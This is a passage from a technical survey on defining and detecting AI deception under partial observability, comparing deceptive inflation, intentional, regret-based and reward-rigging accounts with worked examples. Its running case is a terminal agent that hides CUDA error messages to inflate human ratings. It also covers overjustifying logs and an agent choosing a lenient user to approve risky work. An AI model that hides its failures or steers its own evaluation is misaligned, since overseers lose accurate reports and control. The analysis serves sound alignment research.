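Suppose the terminal agent's payoff is its apparent return. Hiding errors averages 4.5 and attempting the installation openly averages 3.5. If we fix the human's rating of failed installations at −2, the rating they get when errors are hidden, the open attempt also averages ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5. The agent therefore intentionally caused the human's rating of its failures, but not of its successes, which would have been rated 11 in an open attempt anyway.

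This result depends on the reference set, which must include the open attempt for the test to find deception. If the only alternative is to stop after the drivers, which always earns −2, the outcome that closes the gap is the rating of 11 after a success. The agent then intended only the ratings of its successes, and the human has no false belief about those successes, so the test finds no deception. The reference policy here is an option that the agent turned down, whereas in the definition of deceptive inflation it sets a baseline for the human's errors.

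With the open attempt included, the first condition holds. The third does too, because the agent chooses its command before it knows whether the installation will work and hides errors regardless. But the second condition fails, because the human in this example doesn't falsely believe the proposition φ that no installation failed. They would value the silent log at 1 if they knew φ was true and at −5 if they knew it was false. They actually value it at −2, so they are not acting as though they knew φ was true. With ratings this fine-grained, only a human with no suspicion at all would count as deceived.

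Suppose instead that the human can only approve or reject, and approves any log that looks better than −3. They approve the silent log, as they would if they knew nothing had failed, but would reject it if they knew the truth. Their doubts are the same as before, but they now count as falsely believing that nothing failed, so the agent has deceived them. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all-or-nothing may measure deception less precisely than treating it as continuous. The overestimation error is 3 for each hidden failure whichever form the feedback takes, so it avoids this problem.

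### What the intention condition adds

Ward and colleagues include intention partly to exclude accidents. In one example, a submarine honestly reports the location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the other submarine forms a false belief. The condition that S does not believe φ excludes honest mistakes, such as a tennis umpire who wrongly sees a ball as in and calls it in.

The intentional definition also distinguishes between agents that behave identically. Suppose a second terminal agent discards error messages only because its developer rewards short logs. It misleads the human just as badly as the first agent, and it too shows deceptive inflation. But even if it were guaranteed a good rating, it would still prefer to discard the errors, because the open command produces a longer log, so by this definition it does not deceive the human.

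An observer who doesn't know an agent's payoff can still test for intention by fixing an outcome and watching whether the agent changes its behaviour. In the 2024 paper, Ward and colleagues prove that this test gives the same answer as the original if the agent adapts optimally to every change and switches policy only when the new one has a strictly higher payoff. They tried it on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests it had intended to get the user an ambulance.

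The equivalent test for the terminal agent would be to tell it that its rating is already settled and see whether it stops hiding errors. But another of their trials shows that this kind of test can give a wrong result. GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably made the request look more suspicious, so it changed more than the one outcome it was supposed to fix. Under the test, however, the refusal implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives.

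In small games, a program can run the whole deception test. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) checked each new policy against a reference policy in every possible setting and rejected the new policy if it was deceptive. This produced the best honest policy in the war game and in one other game. The method they compared it with, which removes the agent's influence on the other player during training, worked in the war game but failed in the other game, where the agent could earn points only through that influence and so had nothing to learn from. The terminal agent is in the same position, since its only reward is ratings. Their own method needs a safe policy to start from, and checking every setting may become intractable in a realistic environment.

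Some philosophers think a definition of deception should require more of the agent than behaviour. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, argues that typical behavioural definitions include simple, less dangerous forms of deception and give little guidance to researchers looking for deception inside a model. On Berger's definition, a strategic deceiver has internal states that work like beliefs and desires. It represents a proposition as false, wants the target to believe it, and expects its own behaviour to cause that belief. An agent that learned by trial and error to hide its mistakes might have none of these states.

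Berger criticises definitions by Tarsney and Dung, but the objection applies at least as strongly to deceptive inflation, which places no conditions on the agent's internal states. By contrast, the survey *AI Deception* (2025) deliberately sets intentions aside and looks at whether a system's signals cause false beliefs and actions that benefit the system.

### The listener's beliefs and losses

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, also leave out intention, but they measure deception by how the listener fares. In their example, Sam is selling a house to Luca and decides which of its features to mention. Luca has some prior beliefs about the house, updates them using a possibly mistaken model of how Sam talks, and then takes the action that looks best. Sam's deceptiveness is Luca's regret:

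regret = reward from acting on prior beliefs − reward from acting after hearing the speaker

(The printed formula reverses the two terms, which contradicts the explanation after it.) If the regret is positive, Luca would have done better never to have talked to Sam, and Sam was deceptive. If it is negative, Sam was altruistic. Basing the reward on whatever the listener cares about gives a task regret, while basing it on the accuracy of the listener's beliefs gives a belief regret.

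We can apply this to the terminal agent by treating the log as the message and having the human decide whether to check the machine by hand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking loses the human 1 unit of utility, and not checking loses them 4 if an installation has failed. Checking is then worthwhile if they think a failure is more than 25% likely. The table shows two humans with different priors, each reading the logs of the agent that hides its errors. Belief regret is the increase in the gap between the probability they give to a failure and the truth.

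| | Suspicion 0.5 | Suspicion 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for success | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Prior for stopping after the drivers | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Prior for hidden failure | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Prior for visible failure | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability of any failure, before the log | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Probability of any failure, after a silent log | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Belief regret after a hidden failure | −0.10 | 0.08 |
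| Task regret after a hidden failure | 0 | 3 |
| Average belief regret, including successes | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| Average task regret, including successes | −0.5 | 1 |

The silent log makes the more suspicious human think a failure is more likely. When the agent hides a failure, this human's belief is therefore slightly closer to the truth than it would be with no log, though they would check the machine either way. By this measure the agent is altruistic, even though both humans are well below the level of suspicion (5/6) at which hiding errors stops being worthwhile.

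The less suspicious human takes the silent log as reassurance, leaves the machine alone, and loses 4 instead of 1. The two kinds of regret now give opposite results on average. The log improves this human's beliefs because the successes are clear, but it worsens their decisions because they lose more from a missed failure than from an unnecessary check.

The test is so lenient on the agent in the case of the more suspicious human because regret compares the log with no log at all. Showing the errors would have improved this human's beliefs by 0.5 on average, twice as much as hiding them, but regret does not compare the log with better ones the agent could have produced. Some leniency is built in because a listener with an accurate prior and an accurate model of the speaker cannot do worse on average by listening, so the average task regret can be positive only if the prior or the model is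 inaccurate.

The main evidence for the definition is that it partly matches how people use the word "deceptive". Abdulhai and colleagues asked 50 people to rate 1,500 interactions in three scenarios. A combination of the two regrets, fitted by regression, correlated with their ratings at 0.70 for house sales, 0.48 for small talk between colleagues and 0.37 for nutrition advice. Belief regret alone correlated more strongly than task regret alone in all three. GPT-4's ratings had correlations below 0.2 with the human ratings. The researchers leave open whether a speaker is deceptive if the listener's beliefs get slightly worse overall but better on the points that matter for the task.

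A later version of the measure recorded only how far the listener's beliefs moved. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticises this version because it doesn't distinguish movement towards the truth from movement away from it. In the terminal example, an honest success message moves the less suspicious human's probability of a failure by 0.28, while a silent log after a failure moves it by only 0.08, so this version would rate the honest message as more deceptive. The paper's replacement measures how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth before and after the conversation, as the table does. It still uses the listener's prior beliefs as its baseline.

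### Steering what the learner learns

The agent can also mislead the learner about what people value. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. In its example, a child unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor will adopt whichever goal a parent recommends. Success as a banker is easy and brings a reward of 10, while the doctor's goal brings only 1. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, the child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1, even though asking her is worse for either goal.

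A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the average reward function that the learner will end up with. To write this down, let h be the history of everything the agent did and observed, and e(h) the average reward function that the learner infers from h. The process is unriggable if, from any point in the episode onwards,

Σ P(h | π) × e(h), summed over all histories h

is the same for every policy π. A stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. If the parents always agree, for instance, asking either one just reveals what they both think.

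An unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

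Armstrong and colleagues' definitions concern the estimate of what is valuable, which is different from the estimate of how well the agent did. The naive learner illustrates the difference. Suppose it has unlimited comparisons, observations are deterministic and the human's way of reading logs never changes. The learner then infers G_obs after every history. Since e(h) is always G_obs, the sum is G_obs for every policy, so the process is both unriggable and uninfluenceable. Yet an agent that maximises G_obs hides its errors. A learner can therefore be wrong about the return without being open to the kinds of manipulation that Armstrong and colleagues define.

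To prevent rigging, they propose that the agent pursue the reward function the learner would have inferred if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. The agent then gains nothing by steering the learning. This remedy would not help here, because if the learner infers G_obs under every policy, it also infers G_obs under the default one, and the agent still hides its errors.

However, the distinction depends on how we describe the learner. Suppose that after each episode it treats the human's verdict as the reward function. If the log looks like a return of x, the learner adopts a function that gives x to every history. The agent's score for each episode is still G_obs, so the agent acts as before. But the average learned function is now 4.5 everywhere if the agent hides errors and 3.5 everywhere if it doesn't, so the process is riggable, and hiding errors is a way to rig it. Armstrong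 and colleagues note in a footnote that one cannot tell from the function the agent ends up maximising whether the process was riggable, so they assess the learning process and not the agent's behaviour. The earlier description is more natural for RLHF, because developers want a reward model that also applies to later episodes.

Even under the first description, real training may not meet the conditions that make the naive learner unriggable. If observations are noisy, what the learner infers depends on which comparisons it gets, and the agent's behaviour affects which trajectories can be compared. If the human becomes more suspicious after discovering a hidden error, G_obs changes. An agent that could plan across several rounds of training would then have a reason to manage what the human finds out.

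Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so developers must decide a lot in advance to avoid this. People's values can also change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight notions of alignment for that situation and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

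### Where the definitions disagree

The four accounts use different baselines and look at different people's beliefs, which explains most of their disagreements.

| Account | Requires intent | Whose beliefs matter | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | No | The human's, about the return | The best policy |
| Ward and colleagues | Yes | The human's and the agent's, about any proposition | A policy the agent could have followed instead |
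| Abdulhai and colleagues | No | The listener's, about the world | The listener acting on prior beliefs |
| Armstrong and colleagues | No | The learner's, about the reward function | Any other policy |

All four tests can count an agent as misleading even if it states nothing false. This matters for the terminal agent because every line in its log is true, so a test that counted only false statements would always pass this agent. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, would class the missing error message as omission, rather than fabrication or true statements with a misleading emphasis. The intentional definition covers omission because it allows any action as the means of deception, as *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) notes. Regret covers omission because it depends only on what the listener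 believes or does afterwards. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, the child rigs the process just by choosing which parent's answer to hear, even if both parents answer honestly.

Overjustification is harder to detect with the rival accounts. In Example B, the agent convinces a sceptical human that NumPy is installed by producing a long log that the human would rather not read. The human ends up with a true belief, so this is not deception under the intentional definition. Belief regret is negative, so the agent even counts as altruistic. Task regret could include the nuisance of reading the log, but it would be positive only if the human would have been better off with no log at all. We can find the loss only by comparing the long log with the default one, as Lang and colleagues do by using the best policy as the reference.

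Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar waste of effort in a small grid world. Their agent is standing next to the money and knows that its mother will say "banker". Going straight to the money would earn 9.9, but the agent walks over to ask her first and earns 9.5, because only her answer makes the banker's reward function official. Like the agent with the long log, it gives up reward to get evidence that doesn't change what it should do, though here the evidence is about its goal rather than its performance.

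Each rival account also covers something that deceptive inflation leaves out. Suppose the human dislikes reading error messages so much that hiding them is the best policy. Deceptive inflation is measured against the best policy, so an agent that hides the messages is compared with itself and cannot show it. Under the intentional definition, the agent still deceives the human if they approve the silent log only because they think nothing failed. Measuring regret separates false beliefs that lead to a worse decision from those that make no difference to what the human does. Rigging can happen even when the human sees everything. For example, a terminal agent might ask a hurried user, rather than the cautious system administrator, whether a risky installation is worthwhile. Both people may know exactly what the agent did and judge its performance correctly by their own standards, but the agent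 has chosen whose standards apply.

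## Correcting for what the human believes

The naive learner mistakenly treats each of the human's choices as a judgement of what really happened. A learner that knew the human's belief B could correct for this. Lang and colleagues showed that how much of the true return function such a learner could recover depends on the task. It recovers everything it needs in Example B, where the agent can install NumPy silently, but in Example A the agent may still learn to hide CUDA errors.

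### Working backwards from expectations

Like the naive learner, the belief-aware learner first works out the return the human expects from each observation, up to a constant. But it treats these numbers as averages over the trajectories that the human thinks possible. Each observation o therefore gives it one equation:

Σ B(s | o) × G(s) = expected return of o, summed over all possible trajectories s

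The learner knows B and has to solve for the returns G(s). If observations are deterministic and some trajectories look alike, there are fewer equations than unknowns. For example, the evaluator of the robot hand is 82% sure of a grasp when the hand is over the ball, and expects a return of 0.82:

0.82 × G(grasp) + 0.18 × G(parked) = 0.82

The true returns, 1 and 0, solve this equation, but other pairs do too. One is 0.82 and 0.82, the naive learner's answer. Another is 0.1 and 4.1, which would make parking the hand much better than grasping the ball. Knowing exactly what the evaluator believes does not help the learner choose between these solutions.

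The learner can sometimes rule out solutions because a trajectory's return must equal the discounted sum of its states' rewards. The same state can appear in several trajectories, so what the human thinks of one log can reveal something about another.

Lang and colleagues express this with two matrices. The matrix B has a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory, and it maps a return function to the return the human expects given each observation. Its kernel, ker B, contains every change to the return function that leaves all these expected returns the same. The matrix Γ maps a reward function to a return function, and its image, im Γ, contains every return function that some reward function can produce. The ambiguity is the intersection of ker B and im Γ.

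Their Theorem 5.2 states that a return function G̃ predicts exactly the same choices as the true one if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where G′ is in the ambiguity and c is a constant. To prove this, suppose that G̃ and G predict the same choices. Inverting the sigmoid shows that the expectations under G̃ and G must differ by the same constant c for every observation. The human's probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting c from every return lowers every expectation by c. The remaining difference, G̃ − G − c, changes no expectation, which places it in ker B. It is also in im Γ, because G̃, G and the constant all come from reward functions. In the other direction, adding G′ changes no expectation and adding c changes them all equally, so neither affects any choice.

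If the human sees everything, ker B contains only zero and the theorem reduces to the result for full observation. As before, the constant does not affect which policy is best, but G′ can.

### Why Example A stays ambiguous

When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the human gives each command a probability of one half after reading this log. (This is a separate belief from h, their suspicion of a silent log.) Both kinds of success have a return of 11. If we add 100 to a success with errors suppressed and take 100 from an ordinary one, the human still expects ½ × 111 + ½ × (−89) = 11. No other log could have come from either kind of success, so none of the human's choices change. But the best policy does:

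| Policy (p = 0.5, r = 1) | True value | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | 1 |
| Try CUDA openly | 3.5 | −46.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 53 |

A learner that settled on the altered returns would hide errors. Any change above 0.5 is enough to make hiding errors better than trying openly. The opposite change would favour open attempts, and the feedback gives the learner no reason to prefer one change to the other.

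The silent logs are ambiguous too. Stopping after the drivers has a return of 1 and a hidden failure has a return of −5, but both produce the same log, so at a suspicion of 0.5 the human expects −2 from it. Subtracting 3 from the first return and adding 3 to the second makes both −2, which is what the naive learner infers. The same change works for the empty log, and one fixed reward per state can produce all the new returns. So in Example A, knowing B does not even rule out the naive learner's answer.

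### Why Example B has no ambiguity

In Example B, the human can interpret every log with certainty except the silent one, which appears if the agent installed NumPy with the default settings or stopped after Python. The learner can work out the value of stopping from other logs. Suppose that installing Python is worth 1 and doing nothing has a return of 0. The learner can infer from the human's choices that trying to install NumPy without Python has a return of −1, so a failed attempt lowers the return by 1. It can also infer that installing Python and then visibly failing at NumPy has a return of 0. Stopping after Python avoids that loss, so it must have a return of 1.

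That leaves one unknown, the return x of a silent success. A human whose trust t is 0.9 expects 5.5 from the silent log, and a human whose trust is 0.1 expects 1.5:

0.9x + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5

0.1x + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5

Both equations give x = 6, so the learner infers that NumPy is worth 5 whether the human is trusting or sceptical. This ends the cycle in which trust leads the agent to skip NumPy and distrust leads it to produce long logs. As long as the learner tracks the human's changing beliefs, it infers the same returns.

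The calculation relies on an episode in which the agent tries to install NumPy without Python. If the human never judged such an episode, the learner could not separate the value of Python from the penalty for a failed installation, and Example B would be ambiguous too. The theorem assumes that the human compares every possible pair of observations, but a competent agent would rarely make this mistake. A developer might have to have the human compare episodes from a deliberately clumsy agent.

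### Delays, beliefs and noise

Timing can also help the learner find separate rewards for events that look the same to the human. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the human sees a gap in the record and cannot tell which of two hidden states the agent was in. After a short gap the human thinks one state is more likely, but after a longer gap they think both are equally likely. This gives the learner two equations that weight the states' rewards differently, and it can solve them for both rewards.

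In the example where an agent gives up a small reward in state b to hide the bad luck of starting in state a, whether the learner succeeds depends on what the human believes. Let q be the probability the human gives to a start in b when the observation is ambiguous. The learner can recover the true returns unless q = γ(1 − q). With the earlier numbers, q is 0.5 and γ is 0.5, so γ(1 − q) is 0.25, and the learner can recover the true returns and teach the agent to pass through b.

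However, if the human learns that the agent always hides its bad luck, q should fall to 1/3, which equals 0.5 × 2/3. Rewards of −8 for a and −2 for b now produce the same choices as the true rewards of −10 and 2. Under the false rewards, the agent should avoid b, as the naive learner's agent does. This is a coincidence of the numbers, but it means that more accurate beliefs can make the human's feedback less informative.

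Random noise can be easier to correct than observations that always look the same. Suppose action a is worth −1 and action b is worth 2, and each looks like the other a third of the time. A Bayesian human who starts with even odds expects a return of 0 when they see what looks like a, and 1 when they see what looks like b. At β = 1, they pick a over b in about 42% of comparisons. A naive learner estimates that b is better by only 0.31. A learner that knows the noise and the human's beliefs can recover the expected returns of 0 and 1, and from them the true difference of 3, without knowing what the human saw in each comparison.

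This works only for some kinds of noise. For example, with three actions, the noise could make the third produce each possible observation exactly as often as an even mixture of the first two would. The learner then cannot determine the actions' values, even though each action has a different pattern of observations.

### The belief-aware learner in simulation

Lang and colleagues repeated their simulation of both examples with a learner that was given the simulated human's beliefs. They changed only how the reward model predicts a choice. It still adds up its scores for the states in each trajectory, but it then averages these totals over the trajectories the human thinks possible and applies the sigmoid to the averages. They prove that with unlimited data this procedure finds a return function compatible with the feedback, but it could be any compatible one.

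| Setting (r = 1) | Naive learner | Belief-aware learner | Average E- of belief-aware learner's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, h = 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | 0 |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, h = 0.9 | Tries openly | Stops after drivers (best) | 5.4 |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, t = 0.9 | Skips NumPy | Default installation (best) | 0.25 |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, t = 0.1 | Verbose installation | Default installation (best) | 2.25 |

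The belief-aware learner found the best policy in three of the four settings, and the naive learner in none. The theory predicts the two successes with NumPy but not the one with CUDA, because both CUDA settings are ambiguous. Lang and colleagues attribute the CUDA success to luck. All ten runs in that setting gave the same result, so the training procedure probably tends to select some compatible return functions over others. But the feedback does not ensure that it selects the right ones, and in the other CUDA setting this tendency led to an agent that hides errors.

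The correction improves the agent's behaviour but doesn't make the human better informed. The sceptical human in the last row still distrusts a silent log, so they rate the best policy below the verbose installation that the naive learner chose. A developer who judged the two agents by this human's ratings would conclude that the correction had made the agent worse.

### When the correction does harm

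A belief-aware learner can do worse than a naive one when the human's feedback fits more than one set of returns. In Lang and colleagues' Example C.29, an agent chooses between three actions. Actions a and b look the same to the human and are equally good, while action c looks different and is better. Suppose a and b are each worth 1 and c is worth 2. The human judges all three correctly despite being unable to tell a from b, so the naive learner chooses c. If the human gives a and b each a probability of one half, a belief-aware learner can infer only that their returns average 1. Returns of 11 for a, −9 for b and 2 for c also fit the feedback, and a learner that settles on them chooses a.

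Lang and colleagues leave open how a learner should choose between compatible return functions, or how it could act cautiously when it cannot tell them apart. One cautious rule would be to judge each policy by the lowest return it gets under any return function that fits the feedback. This rule works in Example C.29, because c is the only action whose return is the same under all of those functions. The rule fails badly in Example A. If nothing limits the size of the rewards, almost every policy can have an arbitrarily low return under functions that fit the feedback. Among policies that don't randomise, the only exception is to try CUDA without the drivers and show the error, which always has a return of −5. The cautious learner would therefore choose that policy, even though it is certain to fail.

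More information of a different kind would help more than a clever rule. Lang and colleagues suggest combining judgements of partial observations, which are easy to collect, with a few judgements based on a full view, which take more effort. In Example A, a human who could see the commands as well as the log could compare a success with suppressed errors to an ordinary success. Their indifference between the two would rule out the change of 100. Another suggestion is to let the human question the agent about what happened, but this requires a reliable way to find out what the agent knows and put it in terms the human understands.

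### Small errors in the assumed belief

So far the learner has known B exactly, which nobody could in practice. Theorem 5.4 concerns a learner whose version of B is slightly wrong. If there is no ambiguity and the error in B has a size of at most ρ, for a small enough ρ, then

size of the error in G ≤ ρ × (size of G) × Q

Q depends on the true belief matrix and is large if some change to the returns would barely affect the human's expectations. The theorem also limits the error in the value of every policy, and therefore how much true value the learner can lose by choosing the wrong policy. The theorem gives no guarantee if there is any ambiguity or if the error in B is large.

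Small errors in the returns can still change what the agent does. In Example B, suppose the human's trust is t but the learner thinks it is u. The learner then infers that a silent NumPy installation is worth 5t/u instead of 5. With the usual penalty of 1, a verbose success is worth 4, so the learner chooses the default installation only if 5t/u is above 4, that is, if u is less than 1.25t. If the human's trust is 0.1 and the learner thinks it is 0.13, the agent goes back to verbose logs. If the human's trust is 0.9, no overestimate can change the agent's choice, because u cannot exceed 1.

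The learner also needs a source for B other than the human's choices. Lang and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, a learner cannot infer both how people choose and what they value from the same choices. For example, an evaluator who assigns an expected return of 0.82 to the hand over the ball could be 82% sure of a grasp worth 1, or certain of a grasp worth 0.82. A developer could ask evaluators what they think happened, but beliefs differ from person to person.

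A different problem arises if the learner itself cannot see the state, which is the subject of *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026). For a language model, the hidden state might include the user's goals and beliefs. The learner in this work estimates the state by Bayesian updating, using a model of the environment that it has learned from data. Errors in that model enter at every step and can build up. The paper proves that the expected error in the learner's beliefs after t steps is at most

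c × (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α), where α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ)

as long as α is below 1. Here c depends on the errors in the learned model. The number κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap, whatever state the environment is in now, and κ_Φ does the same for observations. If κ_P is 0.8 and κ_Φ is 0.2, then α is 0.68 and the bound never exceeds about 3.1c. If the environment's past fades quickly, old mistakes fade with it.

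These errors then distort the rewards the learner infers. More comparisons reduce the error from limited feedback, but not the error from a wrong model of the environment or a wrong B. More data about the environment would help the learner in the 2026 paper, but not a learner that already sees everything and is mistaken about what the human believes.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré try to make the correction more practical by replacing probabilities for whole trajectories with beliefs about features. Their human belief model specifies which features matter to the human, how strongly each trajectory has each feature, and how strongly the human believes each feature is present in each observation. It can also include limits on how the human might value the features. As before, the human scores an observation by adding up the features' values weighted by these beliefs, while the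 true return weights them by how strongly the features are actually present. To keep the theory simple, the main text has the human report their score directly instead of making choices.

In one of their examples, a developer wants to write stories for a child called Alice. Four features matter, and Alice scores four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
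|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together show that Alice values non-linear telling at 2 and moral lessons at −1. It then follows from story 1 that she values rule-breaking at −2, and from story 3 that she values scariness at 1. Four scores are enough to predict what Alice would think of any story whose features the developer can measure.

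Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the human's scores leave no ambiguity about the returns. This is guaranteed if the features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the features the human believed were present in the observations they scored. The human does not have to be right about those observations.

Their examples about computer code show why. An evaluator scores four programs and overlooks a security vulnerability in one of them. A naive learner would infer that the evaluator does not mind vulnerabilities, since this program gets the same score as a safe one. A learner with the right belief model accounts for the fact that the evaluator never noticed a vulnerability, but it then has no information about how much they dislike one, so it might still settle on a return function that rewards vulnerabilities. The ambiguity disappears once the evaluator scores a fifth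 program and notices a vulnerability in it. They still misjudge the earlier program, but this does no harm because the learner accounts for the mistake.

### Using a belief model that is only approximately right

No developer has a full list of the features a person cares about. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different belief model could replace the true one. One model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and human scores that the other allows. If the replacement covers the true model and is complete, the learner can infer the correct returns without knowing the true model (Theorem 3.2).

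Meeting one of these requirements tends to make the other harder to meet. A more flexible stand-in is more likely to cover the true model, but a covering model's ambiguity is always at least as large as that of the model it covers. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator sees the grid only from one side, so some mirror-image positions look the same. If the learner allows mirror-image positions to have different rewards, it can add 1 to the reward for pressing in one position and subtract 1 from the reward for pressing in its mirror image without changing any of the evaluator's scores. The ambiguity disappears if the learner assumes that the evaluator doesn't care which way round the scene is.

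For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose building the stand-in from foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. The networks would supply both the features of what happened and the features that the human believes are present. The stand-in covers the true model if a single linear map translates both sets of features into the human's. They find this plausible because sparse autoencoders use linear maps to translate a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret.

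Lang and Forré present this as a preliminary proposal and do not test it. A large network represents far more features than any one evaluator uses, which makes coverage more likely but completeness harder. The sparse autoencoder research concerns features of the text that a model processes, and predicting which of those features a particular person would miss is a further step. In the example with four programs, if the network wrongly predicted that the evaluator would notice the vulnerability, the learner would again conclude that the evaluator does not mind it.

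## When an agent that shares the human's goals would withhold information

In the cases so far, agents have hidden things because training rewarded them for how good their work looked. An agent with exactly the human's goals would not have that reason. But in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Scott Emmons, Caspar Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell prove that even an ideal assistant sometimes does best by withholding information it could show the human without giving anything else up.

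### Assistance games

An assistance game has two players, a human and an AI assistant, who both receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, on what both players do, and on a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ, so the assistant has to learn about it from the human's behaviour. In the partially observable version, each player gets their own observations of the world and chooses actions based on everything they have observed and done so far.

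A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair earns a higher average total reward. An assistant's policy is a best response if it does as well as possible given how the human behaves, which may be far from ideal.

RLHF can be modelled as an assistance game in which the human can only pick the better of two trajectories. In most assistance games, the human also makes decisions that affect the reward, so information can improve those decisions as well as the human's ratings. The theory describes what an ideal assistant would do but doesn't explain how to train one.

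### What counts as interference

To define interference, Emmons and colleagues use a standard idea from statistics for when one observation gives the human less information than another. A signal is at most as informative as another if someone could generate it from the other without knowing the state of the world, perhaps with the help of random numbers. For example, a thermometer reading rounded to whole degrees is strictly less informative than the original reading in tenths, because anyone can round the original but nobody can recover the tenths from the rounded number.

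An action interferes with observations if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the human a strictly more informative observation. The baseline is this otherwise equivalent action, rather than the best policy, which was the baseline for deceptive inflation.

This changes which cases count as interference. In Example B, a silent NumPy installation does not interfere, because the alternative, a long log that the human dislikes, would lower the reward. But the robot that stands still when it could read the phone book aloud does interfere if reading aloud would not lower the reward, even though it does not mislead its owner about the return.

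The definition also ignores what the human already knows. If the human has seen which version of Linux a machine runs, an assistant that keeps them from seeing it again may still count as interfering. Emmons and colleagues accept such oddities to keep the definition simple, since their results don't depend on these oddities.

### Uncertain but calibrated

A person's beliefs are calibrated if, for example, the things they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time. A human who knows the rules of the game and the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs even if the assistant interferes with what they observe. They treat the interference as part of how states produce observations and apply Bayes' rule. If the assistant changes its policy between rounds, the human also needs to know the rule for those changes. A human who is unsure of the policy can still form calibrated beliefs by using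 a prior over possible policies, as long as that prior is calibrated.

Suppose an assistant succeeds in installing CUDA half the time and always discards the output. A human who knows this will correctly believe there is a 50% chance that the installation worked. They know less than they would with a log, but they don't hold a false belief. Emmons and colleagues therefore call this interference rather than deception.

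Deceptive inflation, by contrast, happens only if the human's beliefs do not adjust to the agent's policy. In a special case from Lang and colleagues, the human knows every policy they judge. No policy can then look better than the best one, so deceptive inflation relative to the best policy cannot happen.

### An assistant that turns logging on

In one of Emmons and colleagues' games, the assistant works on a remote machine where logging is off by default. It can try to install CUDA without a log, so the human sees nothing, or turn logging on first, so the human sees whether the installation worked. The installation works half the time either way. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Not running it is worth 0.

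Without a log, running the experiment yields ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −0.5 on average, so the human does better by not running it and getting 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a success and gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on and reveals its own failures, because an error message lets the human avoid an experiment that would fail. In Example A, where an error message would lower the rating, RLHF produced an agent that hides errors.

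Theorem 4.2 generalises this. If the assistant has no private information, meaning that the human's observations determine the assistant's, then at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. The proof takes any optimal pair and replaces each interfering action with the more informative alternative. The human can mentally reduce the better observation to the one they would have had, as with rounding a temperature, and then act as before. They know when to do this because they know everything the assistant has seen. The world and the rewards are unchanged, so the new pair is also optimal.

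### Filtering as a way to inform

The argument fails if the assistant knows something the human doesn't. In another example, the human asks for a list of the CUDA versions they could install. There are 10 versions. Some are available, some are compatible with the other software on the machine, and at least one is always both. The list shows the human which versions are available, while the assistant sees which are compatible. The assistant can remove any versions from the list but cannot send a message. The human then picks a version, and both players get 1 if it is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

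Suppose versions 3, 5 and 8 are available but only version 8 is compatible. A human who sees the full list has a one in three chance of picking the right version. If the assistant removes the other two, the human is certain to pick version 8 and get the reward. The human doesn't have to know about the filter, because they pick from the list as they would have done anyway.

The assistant has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions, one for each set of versions it could remove, and all but one of them interfere. Every optimal pair of policies requires the assistant to interfere. This seems to contradict the classic theorem that more information never makes a single decision-maker's best achievable result worse.

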